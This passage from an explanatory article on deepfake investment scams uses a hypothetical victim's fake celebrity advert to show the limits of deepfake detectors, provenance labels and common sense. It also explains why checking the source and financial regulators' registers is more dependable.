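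Flaws are still worth noticing. If Federer's lips don't match his words, Paul has a reason to be suspicious, although bad dubbing and heavy compression can cause the same mismatch in a genuine video. He can't tell from a perfect match whether the video is genuine.

Clumsy fakes may survive because they filter out people who would spot the scam. The ACSI column on the fake astronaut explained badly written parcel notices the same way. A fake broker has to spend hours on the phone with each victim, and would rather not spend them on people who notice odd mouth movements in a video.

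### Detectors and false alarms

Software can find traces that people miss. Developers train a detector on many recordings or images labelled as genuine or fake, until it picks up statistical patterns that generators leave in the pixels or the sound. The detector then scores each new file and marks it as fake if the score passes a threshold.

Attivissimo was cautious about deepfake detectors in 2023, and that October L'Indipendente published an article headlined *I rivelatori di deepfake rischiano di fare più male che bene* ("Deepfake detectors risk doing more harm than good"). In November 2026 ANSA reported on a detector whose makers put its accuracy above 98%.

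Even when a detector is 98% accurate, the share of its alarms that are correct depends on how many of the files are fake. If 100 out of 10,000 videos are fake, a detector that is right 98% of the time on both fake and genuine videos catches 98 of the fakes. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 genuine videos, which makes 198 false alarms. Only about a third of its 296 alarms are correct. The table shows the same detector's results when fakes are more common.

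| Fakes among 10,000 videos | Fakes flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Fakes missed | Share of cleared videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 198 | 33% | 2 | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 98% | 100 | 2% |
| 9,500 | 9,310 | 10 | 99.9% | 190 | 28% |

Paul's situation is closest to the bottom row, because a celebrity who offers strangers a way to get rich is nearly always fake. An alarm would add little to what he should already assume. A clean result would be dangerous, because more than a quarter of the videos the detector cleared would be fakes.

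A platform that scans everything its users upload is nearer the top row. If it blocked every video the detector flagged, most of the blocked videos would be genuine. This is the best argument for a high threshold like Meta's 95%, but it doesn't justify running doubtful adverts at a higher price. Meta could hold them back until the advertiser proves their identity.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If 100 of 10,000 videos were fake, a program that labelled every video genuine would be right 99% of the time.

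Detectors also tend to do worse outside the laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected video, audio and images that had circulated online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well detectors separate fake from genuine, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on this video, 48% lower on the audio and 45% lower on the images than on older academic collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The exact numbers are out of date because generators and detectors have both improved since 2024, but the reason for the drop still applies. A detector learns the traces of the generators it has seen, and fraudsters can use others.

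Even a perfect detector of manipulated media would not reliably identify fraud, because harmless images can be partly artificial and fraudsters can use genuine footage. Attivissimo noted in 2023 that some Samsung phones replaced the Moon in their owners' photographs with a better picture from memory. A fraudster, meanwhile, can put a false caption under a genuine video of Federer.

### Provenance labels

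Another approach is to label files when someone creates them. Under the C2PA standard, a participating camera or program attaches a record of how it made or edited the file, with a digital signature that exposes later tampering. Il Sole 24 Ore describes the system as a register of provenance, not an AI detector. The system works only if the creator chooses to take part. A fraudster can use software that adds no label, or remove one by taking a screenshot or recording the screen.

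Honest users lose their labels too, because social networks often delete or damage the data during upload. In 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. An intact label can help a newspaper show that a video is its own, but a missing label doesn't show whether a video is real or fake, so Paul can't use labels to judge the advert.

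### Checking the source

Attivissimo's 2023 rule of trusting only photographs that a reliable source vouches for has held up much better than any list of flaws. Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità gives similar advice in 2026, telling people to identify who published something, ask why, and check whether several respected media report it. It also urges caution with tools advertised as identifying deepfakes with certainty.

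For Paul, this means leaving the page he is on. In his padlock column, Attivissimo recommends typing a site's name by hand or using a saved bookmark instead of following a link. If Paul opens *Blick* that way and searches for the interview, he won't find it. This is an independent check, like ringing a relative back on a known number.

Common sense is less dependable. The Swiss leaflet raises the good question of why Federer would discuss his investments in public, but criminals have anticipated it. They now also publish adverts and articles about celebrities who have supposedly been beaten up for revealing their investment secrets.

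Even a real interview would not show that the investment is sound, because celebrities sometimes recommend bad ones. Paul needs to check the company itself. After the ENI case, Polizia di Stato advised investors to check that a firm is registered with Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, and to look for warnings about it on Consob's site. Paul would consult Finma, the Swiss equivalent. Fraudsters can use an authorised firm's name, so Paul should also contact the firm using details he has found himself.

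He has to go to the regulator's own website for this. In August 2024 the Bank of Italy warned of videos that imitated the faces and voices of officials from financial authorities, including its own, as VareseNews' *Banca d'Italia* (2024) reported. A video of an official vouching for an investment is therefore no more reliable than one of Federer doing so.

Checking the register works however convincing the deepfake is, and it is still worth doing after Paul has paid the first CHF 250. If the firm isn't listed, he should stop paying, keep the messages and screenshots, and go to the police quickly, while they may still be able to have the money blocked abroad.
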